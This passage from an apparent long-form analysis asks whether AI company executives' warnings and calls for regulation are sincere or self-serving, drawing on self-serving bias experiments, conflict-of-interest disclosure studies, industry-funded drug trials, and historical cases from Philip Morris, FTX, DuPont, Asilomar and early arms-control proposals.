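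Warning students about the bias did not help. Those who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Telling students to write down the weaknesses in their own case did help. About half of the 98 students got this instruction, and the gap between opponents' guesses fell to $4,676, small enough to be due to chance. Among those pairs, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Some students may have been trying to please the experimenters, since the instruction also told them that disputants tend to be too optimistic.

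These participants were students who simulated litigation for course credit. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) replicated the basic finding, also in a laboratory. The evidence on professionals is thinner but points the same way. Babcock and colleagues cite signs of the bias in experienced trial lawyers and in people who negotiate teachers' contracts. Working lawyers partly choose their clients, however, so an overconfident lawyer may have taken the case because he already believed in it. The experiments avoid this problem.

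### Advisers who admit their conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The assumption is that a listener who knows about the bias will subtract the right amount, as the government did in the cheap-talk example when it took 10 points off the company's figure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. A listener then saw the suggestion, looked at the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and estimated its value. All listeners earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their listener was accurate, but others earned more when the listener guessed too high, and the experimenters told only some of the listeners about this conflict.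 Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the figures for this experiment and for a follow-up that used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jars: adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Jars: adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Jars: listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
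| Jars: size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Houses: adviser's advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: listener's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount the advice and because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Listeners did discount the advice, but too little. In the jar experiment, listeners who knew of the conflict departed from the advice by about $4 more than listeners whose advisers had no conflict, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher. In the house experiment, disclosure raised the discount by about $14,000 and the advice by about $19,000. Listeners' earnings per house fell from $1.37 to $0.87.

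The results are less clear than the main finding suggests. Most students undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right ($18.14, against a true average of $18.16), even though individual errors were larger than without disclosure. In both experiments, the rise in listeners' estimates after disclosure could have been due to chance. Cain says it would be a mistake to conclude that disclosure is generally counterproductive, and he expects it to help experienced listeners such as institutional investors.

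Later work has not settled the matter. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) returned to the two mechanisms and still found that disclosure could backfire. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) used a coin-jar market in which advisers had reputations to protect. It also found that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and concluded that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges that laboratory results are mixed and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might soften the harm. But it argues that the experiments favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

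The advisers in Cain's experiments, by contrast, mostly were exaggerating on purpose. They also gave a private estimate, for which they were paid for accuracy, and it hardly changed when their interests did. In the experiment with houses, it moved by less than $1,000, while their advice rose by more than $50,000. Both groups had money at stake, but only the litigants fooled themselves. One plausible reason is that a file of conflicting testimony leaves far more room for selective reading than a jar of coins or a list of comparable house prices. If so, self-serving bias should be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous and nobody will soon find out the answer.

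### Company-funded drug trials

Medicine offers a test outside the laboratory, with far more at stake. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. The review pooled 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total.

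Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The review supports almost no conclusion about harms, because only four papers had usable data and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

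The sponsored studies' methods were about as good as those of other studies on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checklists can't explain. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect "these subtle but systematic biases".

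That reading goes a little beyond the data. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, in which case some of the difference would reflect better drugs. The Cochrane version says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but the journal version, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2018), says only that sponsored studies have them. The pattern also isn't universal. Six of eleven studies of surgical research listed in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* didn't find the association.

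The review also found that written conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). This is harder to explain by sponsors having better drugs. A better drug might produce better results, but it isn't a reason to write a conclusion that the results don't support. The review doesn't show whether those writers knowingly misled readers or believed their own conclusions.

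A risk ratio of 1.27 is a reason to give a sponsored trial less weight, but a poor reason to disregard it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among heavily cited trials from those years, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and about 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. But trials become heavily cited partly because the treatment worked, which raises both numbers.

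### What carries over to the AI companies

An AI executive could sincerely overestimate the power of the company's product, and therefore its danger, or the company's ability to build it safely. Critics who call the warnings marketing are usually thinking of the product's power, but the experiments bear more directly on the belief about safety.

The litigants overrated the strength of their own side's position, and an executive who is too confident in his company's safety work makes the same mistake. He has a side, the evidence is ambiguous, and he reads it after taking the job. His belief also excuses what he is already doing, a point Mowshowitz makes about Amodei. The litigants could not both be right about what the judge would decide. Likewise, if each of several rival AI companies thinks it is the careful one that ought to be in front, most of them are wrong, though all of them may be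 sincere.

The findings apply less clearly to overrating a product's power. The sponsorship review partly supports the comparison, since companies' studies are a little too likely to find that their products work. But a warning is an unusual efficacy claim, like a drug company announcing that its pill is potent enough to kill. It may impress investors, but it may also invite lawsuits and regulation, so it isn't clear which belief is more profitable. Power is also easier to check than safety, because customers and outside testers can try a model within days of its release. Nobody gets comparable feedback on whether a company could control a system that doesn't exist yet.

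If the bias about safety is the larger of the two, executives' warnings could understate the danger from their own systems, and listeners who discount those warnings because the executives have a stake would underestimate the danger even more.

The same bias can affect the rules a company asks for. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis in which people set fair pay for ten hours' work, given that someone else had received $25 for seven. People who imagined doing the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined the other person doing them said $30.29. By analogy, a company could propose audits that its rivals can't afford and sincerely think the proposal fair.

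Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than one might hope. Amodei and Altman are widely known to run AI companies, but listeners still have to guess how much to adjust for that, and in which direction. Even listeners who try to ignore a figure may fail. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some had read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The students' answers still moved toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. An executive who gives a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe probably influences the estimates of even those who distrust him.

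Asking executives whether they are sincere would not measure either bias. An unbiased executive, a sincere but biased one and a liar would all say yes, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Babcock's group could measure the bias because they assigned people to sides at random and compared the two sides' guesses about the same award. Amodei was not randomly assigned to Anthropic. If people at AI companies are more confident than outsiders that AI can be built safely, the job may have made them so, or confident people may have taken the job. Employees' shareholdings raise the same difficulty.

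The experiments suggest that an opinion someone put on record before he had a stake deserves more weight than one he formed while on the payroll, since litigants who read the file before learning their role disagreed less. The gap between results and conclusions in the drug trials is a reason to read a company's test data before its summary. A company that wanted to correct its own judgement could have its staff write down, in detail, why its safety plan might fail. The students wrote in private and were rewarded for accuracy, so a list that lawyers had edited for publication would probably help less.

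## Industries that asked for regulation or warned about their own products

Few companies publish candid reasons why their plans might fail, so outsiders often judge AI companies by how other industries have behaved. The conclusions from this approach, called the outside view, depend on which industries one picks. A Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial, carried by the Times Leader in 2026, traced Amodei's call for rules to "the old playbook of regulatory capture" and likened it to a Nevada power company's fight to keep its monopoly. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, chose restaurants and cars instead. He grants that big restaurant chains can probably follow the rules more cheaply than small cafes. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks the public is better off with food safety rules.

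AI companies more closely resemble established firms that asked for regulation, and firms that knew their own products were dangerous, than they do the power company or the restaurants. The power company wasn't warning anyone about electricity, and Kahn doesn't claim that restaurants asked for health inspectors. The history of firms asking for regulation gives a listener reason to suspect the AI companies. But firms with dangerous products have mostly denied the danger, so a public warning is unusual and harder to attribute to business habit.

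### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to welcome his attempts to get rid of expensive ones, but some companies were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why, using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays as an example. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too, because they have no legal competition on Sundays. Yandle thought the most successful arrangements of this kind depended on a genuine public concern, such as alcohol. He found the same desire to limit competition in the thirteenth century, when London's weavers had Magna Carta require all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions.

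*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) added that bootleggers usually care about the details of a rule, whereas Baptists may care most about the broad principle. Bootleggers want to limit competition, not consumption, so they would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, for example. Yandle's best illustration is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner western coal. Sulphur pollution was a real hazard, but the rule was a wasteful way to reduce it.

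The theory explains who will support a rule, but it can't show whether the hazard exists. Yandle applied it to the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and pointed out that American corn growers were using global warming to defend their ethanol subsidy. An Enron division that produced renewable energy had also endorsed President Clinton's climate plan. Yandle also objected, reasonably, that growing emissions in developing countries would largely offset the cuts the treaty required.

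### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, is the example that best matches what people suspect of AI companies. In 1994 its president and the heads of other tobacco companies denied to Congress that nicotine was addictive. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the industry sued, and it won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. But a few weeks before that ruling, Philip Morris had announced that it was open to some regulation. It then spent years lobbying for a law that would give the FDA authority over cigarettes.

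In *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review comment written in 2009 before the federal tobacco law passed, Barker explains what Philip Morris had to gain from it. The company had fallen from second in Fortune magazine's ranking of America's most admired corporations in 1990 to 147th in 1997. In 1998 the big cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion. Barker argues that federal regulation would improve the company's image, replace a patchwork of state and local rules, discourage lawsuits and make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. He compares the company to the railroads, which came to support federal regulation in the 1880s once they realised it was inevitable and might end their price wars.

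Philip Morris cared a great deal about the details. When a draft bill in 2000 left out protection against damages claims under state law, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company also criticised two early bills in public while rallying support for them in private, because it didn't want to appear to be dictating terms. Its public opposition was therefore not proof that those bills would hurt it.

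UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found plans in the company's internal papers to divide public health groups and set itself apart from other tobacco companies. Its competitors complained that the law would strengthen the market leader's position, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. Analysts thought that limits on advertising would protect Marlboro, which was already well known. Barker was less sure, because less advertising would probably also shrink the cigarette market.

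President Obama signed the tobacco regulation law in June 2009 and presented it as a victory over decades of tobacco lobbying. The next morning, Philip Morris's home page advertised the company's support for federal regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009).

Smoking was certainly a real hazard, killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, but whether the law helped is harder to say. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) listed its strengths and weaknesses in *Compromise or Capitulation?*. The law let the FDA restrict advertising, order changes to what cigarettes contain and lower their nicotine, and it banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate. But it didn't ban menthol, and it prohibited the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero. Products already on the market in February 2007 needed no approval,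 while most new ones did. Yandle regards lighter treatment of existing products as a sign that bootleggers have influenced the rules.

Glantz and his co-authors opposed the compromise, but they wrote that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris was the market leader. If they were right, the company's gain was not evidence that the law was bad.

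The flavour ban probably reduced youth smoking, though estimates differ widely. According to *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*, youth smoking fell by 17 per cent and youth use of any tobacco by 6 per cent. The second figure is smaller because some young people switched to products that were still legal, such as cigars. Researchers at George Mason University estimated that smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds fell by 43 per cent.

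The FDA has achieved much less with its new powers. *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?* (Food and Drug Law Institute, 2025), by a former policy director of the agency's tobacco centre, reports that since 2009 the FDA has not put into effect any final rule that would significantly reduce the harm from tobacco. He blames much of this on a lack of White House support, so the text of the law may not be the main problem. In January 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes, and shares in Altria, Philip Morris USA's parent company, rose as much as 1.9 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Menthol Cigarette Ban Proposal Nixed by Trump Administration* (2025).

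Barker had predicted that any rule Philip Morris disliked would lead to a lawsuit, and he was right. The law ordered graphic warnings on cigarette packs, but American packs still don't carry them. In August 2026 a federal appeals court kept the warnings on hold because the FDA had required eleven of them and Congress had listed only nine, according to *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight. In a separate case, Philip Morris USA persuaded a judge in Georgia to strike down the same rule because the FDA had failed to disclose key data. The FDA is appealing that decision. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence that it will accept the rules that follow.

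### Sam Bankman-Fried and cryptocurrency

In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the Bahamas-based cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was probably the best-known person in his industry asking Congress to regulate it. He testified to congressional committees and backed the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill that would have given much of the responsibility for regulating cryptocurrency trading to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Many in the industry preferred the CFTC to the stricter Securities and Exchange Commission. FTX already owned an exchange with a CFTC licence, so it was well placed to comply. Developers of decentralised exchanges, which competed with FTX and use software to let people trade without a company in the middle, complained that they might be unable to comply at all.

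FTX went bankrupt that November. It had secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of its customers' money. Days after the collapse, a Vox reporter asked Bankman-Fried in a message whether his talk about good regulation had been "just PR", and he replied that it had. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Few cases of strategic positioning are clearer, but the hazard was real, and Bankman-Fried was causing it. Rules like the ones he asked for seem to have worked where they already existed. The CFTC required FTX's licensed American exchange, LedgerX, to keep customers' money separate from its own, and that money was safe. FTX's Japanese customers also got their money back, largely because Japan had similar rules. The bill never became law, and it might not have prevented most of the losses, because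 FTX's main exchange was outside the United States.

### Companies that hid what they knew

In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress that he believed it was not. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* shows that the industry had a practical reason to deny addiction. Its trade association wrote in a memo that the claim of addiction was "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company can't easily defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. In 2009 a federal appeals court reviewed the industry's record of deceiving the public and concluded that "we are not dealing with accidental falsehoods or sincere attempts to persuade".

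The makers of leaded petrol behaved similarly. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. After five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died from exposure to the additive in 1924, Midgley washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that it was safe. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General investigated, but they resumed them the next year and defended the product for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

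Exxon's scientists began briefing its managers about global warming in 1977. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and two co-authors reported in Science that 63 to 83 per cent of the scientists' projections had been accurate. But in public, Exxon's leaders emphasised how uncertain the science was. The company denies that it misled anyone. In 1998 Shell left an industry group that opposed the Kyoto protocol, but Yandle notes that Shell was then promoting natural gas, which would gain from limits on carbon, in countries with large coal reserves.

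If AI companies were following these examples, they would be telling the public that their products are safe, so ordinary corporate habit does not explain their warnings. The warnings may be sincere. They may also be marketing, since talk of dangerously powerful AI may attract customers, while admitting that cigarettes kill drives them away.

Philip Morris also shows that a company may admit a hazard once denial stops helping it. In 1997 it conceded that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", after public opinion had turned against it and the courts had begun to. Doctors had by then been warning about cigarettes for decades, so the admission revealed nothing new. It is harder to explain a company's warning this way when outsiders can't yet prove the danger, because the company has less to gain from admitting it.

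### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, questioned the theory but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

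DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s and then cut back the search. In 1980 it helped found an industry alliance that opposed further American limits on the chemicals. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the following year DuPont and the alliance supported international limits. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

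Even then DuPont resisted going further. Three US senators reminded its chief executive, Richard Heckert, of the company's promise, and in early March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well. Before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, which was more than the treaty required.

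DuPont had commercial reasons to support a treaty. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and the substitutes would sell at higher prices. It also risked facing strict American rules that its European competitors would escape. The management scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont had used regulation to create a profitable new market. Their argument explains DuPont's support for limits better than the timing of that support. DuPont had no substitute ready to sell in 1986, and its British rival ICI developed the main replacement for refrigerators at about the same time. In 1988 the scientific evidence changed within days of Heckert's letter, while DuPont's commercial position stayed much the same. DuPont probably decided to stop production because of both the evidence and the market.

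The science was right, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1995. The treaty also worked, and a United Nations assessment in 2023 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040. But some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later had to agree to limit those too.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

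In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

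In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and the most dangerous would not go ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

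The moratorium delayed the scientists' own work in a very competitive field, which is good evidence that they were sincere. They still had interests to protect. Guidelines from the agency that funded them were easier to work under than an act of Congress, and many biologists lobbied against binding rules when lawmakers proposed them in 1977. Two signers of the letter, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had also invented a technique that Stanford set out to patent in 1974. They stood to lose money if the public became too frightened of it, so the warning mostly went against their commercial interests.

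Many biologists later decided that the fears had been exaggerated. James Watson soon regretted signing the letter. In the late 1970s, researchers fed and injected mice with bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus, and the mice generally did not become infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines several times, and no known epidemic has come from this research.

The signers had said only that the danger was possible and that nobody had measured it. A temporary pause can be a sensible response to a risk that turns out to be small, and this one lasted less than a year. A more serious criticism is that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. At about that time, the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to develop them using genetic engineering.

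### Comparing the cases

| Case | Motive | Was the hazard real? | Was the rule good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris asks for FDA regulation | Strategic, according to its own papers | Yes | Mixed: it probably reduced youth smoking, but few later rules took effect |
| Bankman-Fried asks for cryptocurrency rules | Strategic, by his own admission | Yes, and he was causing it | Never enacted, though similar rules worked elsewhere |
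| Cigarette, leaded petrol and oil companies deny or play down hazards | To protect sales and avoid liability | Yes | They mostly fought the rules, and removing lead from petrol clearly helped |
| DuPont supports limits on CFCs | Mixed | Yes | Yes, though some substitutes warmed the climate |
| Biologists pause their experiments | Mostly sincere, with a wish to avoid legislation | Mostly overstated | Disputed: it was cautious and easy to relax, but ignored weapons |

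Apart from the companies that denied hazards, there are four cases, and the danger was real in three of them. Four cases are far too few to establish a base rate. Even with a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 75 per cent would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. This sample is not random. People remember these cases because cigarettes kill, FTX collapsed and the ozone layer thinned, and historians would have paid less attention to a company that asked for protection against a danger that never appeared.

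Companies have also profited from false alarms, especially about competitors' products. In the 1880s American dairy interests told Congress that margarine was unwholesome, and in 1886 they won a tax on it, though margarine was not generally a danger to health. DuPont also hoped to profit from an alarm, but that one was true. These examples give no reason to think that a profit motive is more common behind false alarms than behind true ones.

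The comparison with AI is also weaker than it looks, because none of these companies said its own product might kill everyone. Doctors could count deaths from smoking, and scientists could measure the ozone layer. Much of what AI executives fear hasn't happened, so the evidence is less direct. Asilomar is the closest match, since the biologists also feared something that had never happened. They were the most clearly sincere people in the table and the ones who overestimated the danger, though one case is little evidence of a pattern.

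What speakers stand to gain predicts the kind of rule they will want better than it predicts whether their warnings are true. Philip Morris wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits, and Bankman-Fried wanted a regulator that suited FTX. DuPont asked for international limits that would bind its European rivals too, and the biologists preferred guidelines from their own funding agency to a law. Someone who knew what each stood to gain could have guessed much of this, but couldn't have worked out whether smoking causes cancer or CFCs destroy ozone.

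A rule can benefit the company that supports it and still be a good rule. DuPont wanted worldwide limits on CFCs because American limits alone would have shifted business to foreign companies. Worldwide limits were also necessary to protect the ozone layer, since CFCs do the same damage whichever country releases them.

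## Arms limits proposed by states that stood to gain

Governments could make DuPont and all its competitors obey a limit, but no higher authority can make governments obey the weapons limits they propose. Each government therefore has to judge for itself whether a rival's offer is honest or a way to get ahead. Historians can sometimes check those judgments decades later, because governments open their archives more often than companies do.

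In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states give one another into signals and indices. A signal, such as an ambassador's assurance, gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers trust because they think the sender can't fake it. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes indices as too costly, or too integral to the state, for a deceiver to copy. Some costly signals are indices, but an index need not be deliberate. A seismograph's record of an underground explosion, for example, is evidence about a country's weapons programme whatever its diplomats say. Jervis knew that states try to fake indices too, for example by parking dummy tanks where enemy aircraft will photograph them,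 so signals and indices differ only in how hard they are to fake.

### The Tsar asks for a freeze

On 24 August 1898 Count Muraviev, the Russian foreign minister, handed ambassadors in St Petersburg a proposal from Tsar Nicholas II for a conference on peace and "a possible reduction of excessive armaments". The proposal "astonished the civilised world", according to The Spectator's *News of the Week*. A second circular in January 1899 set out an agenda, whose main item was an agreement not to enlarge armies, navies or military budgets for a fixed period. Econlib's *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament* reprints this circular.

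Russia needed relief from military spending. Germany and France had just paid to re-equip their armies with faster-firing artillery, and Russia and Austria had not. A few weeks after the proposal, The Spectator relayed a report from the Times correspondent in St Petersburg that the new guns might cost Russia £12 million, though it thought the figure exaggerated. According to the history site 239 Days, many delegates at the conference in The Hague in May 1899 suspected that Russia, busy expanding in the Far East, had proposed disarmament because it couldn't keep up.

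They were largely right. Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) retold an account from the Daily Telegraph's correspondent in St Petersburg. In that account, Muraviev showed Sergei Witte, the finance minister, a paper at Easter 1898 in which the war minister, General Kuropatkin, proposed that Russia and Austria agree not to buy the new guns. Witte objected that this would reveal Russia's poverty and suggested a general proposal to all the powers instead. The correspondent was a friend of Witte's and may have given him too much credit, but documents from the Russian archives later confirmed that Kuropatkin's plan to avoid buying guns came first.

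The Tsar may still have been sincere. He had been reading the financier Ivan Bloch, who argued that modern firepower would turn any war between great powers into a ruinous stalemate. The Russian historian Istyagin, drawing on new archive material, stresses that Russian diplomats formed an unusual alliance with the international peace movement, and that together they spread the argument that a world war would be a disaster for everyone who fought in it. The First World War proved that argument correct, even though Russia had a financial motive for making it.

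At The Hague, Russia asked for a five-year freeze on the size of armies. A German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that an army's strength also depends on its railways, training and reserves, so a limit on numbers would not bind everyone equally. The conference rejected the freeze but agreed on some rules of war and, as the reference publisher EBSCO notes, on a voluntary court of arbitration that still exists. Russia's rivals were suspicious of its motives, and it had given them no evidence of its sincerity beyond its own statements. It went ahead with the naval expansion it had approved earlier in 1898, and it adopted a quick-firing gun of its own in 1900.

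### Hughes names the ships

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 with an offer that was much harder to dismiss. He called for a ten-year halt to building battleships and other large warships, and for the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap 1.8 million tons of them. He listed the ships by name, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference*. He started with American ships, and the American share was the largest. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts it at 30 ships totalling 846,000 tons, half of them still under construction. Britain would give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000.

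Hughes had less to lose than these figures suggest. The same article points out that Congress was in an isolationist mood and would not have supported a vigorous naval build-up. He was partly offering to scrap ships that America might never have finished if Britain and Japan scrapped ships they already had at sea.

The Japanese navy wanted a fleet at least 70 per cent as large as America's, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and some of its officers thought Hughes meant to make Japan permanently inferior. But Japan also had budget problems. Prime Minister Takahashi told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the conference would let the country cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future".

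The Americans also had the advantage of reading the delegates' telegrams. Their codebreaking office, the Black Chamber, run by Herbert Yardley, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. One showed that Japan would settle for 60 per cent if it had to. Hughes held out for that figure, and Japan accepted it. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. The Japanese learned about the codebreaking only ten years later, when Yardley revealed it in a 1931 book.

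The resulting treaty fixed the battleship fleets of America, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. The navies had to make the condemned ships unfit for war within six months after the treaty took effect and finish scrapping them within eighteen. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, about three-quarters complete, in target practice. The treaty had no inspectors, but a new battleship would have been hard to hide because it took years to build in a large shipyard.

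The limits on battleships held until Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. The navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Japan and Italy also exceeded the size limit. Hughes's offer suited American politics and relied partly on intercepted messages, but it led to the most successful arms agreement of its time because the other governments also wanted to save money.

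### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. One of its war plans that January assumed it had 196, but the real number was about seven, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In March a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, to hand all dangerous nuclear work to a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the uranium mines and spread its reactors and factories among many countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the drafters believed in the plan.

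President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a Soviet proposal five days later. The table follows Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the two proposals.

| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of resources, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
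| American bombs | Kept until the control system is working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty's taking effect |
| Who controls the technology | The new authority runs dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | Each state, under two committees of the Security Council |
| Punishment for cheating | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Whatever each state's own law provides, with the veto kept |

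Each plan would have let the side proposing it keep its advantage longest. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal where its uranium was and how far its research had got while America still had every bomb, and America could then have walked out. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrets about its science and its uranium, and that America was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have disarmed within months while the Soviet bomb project carried on in a closed country.

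Each side read the other's offer as a trick. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Baruch concentrated on the veto, which mattered less than he supposed. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed.

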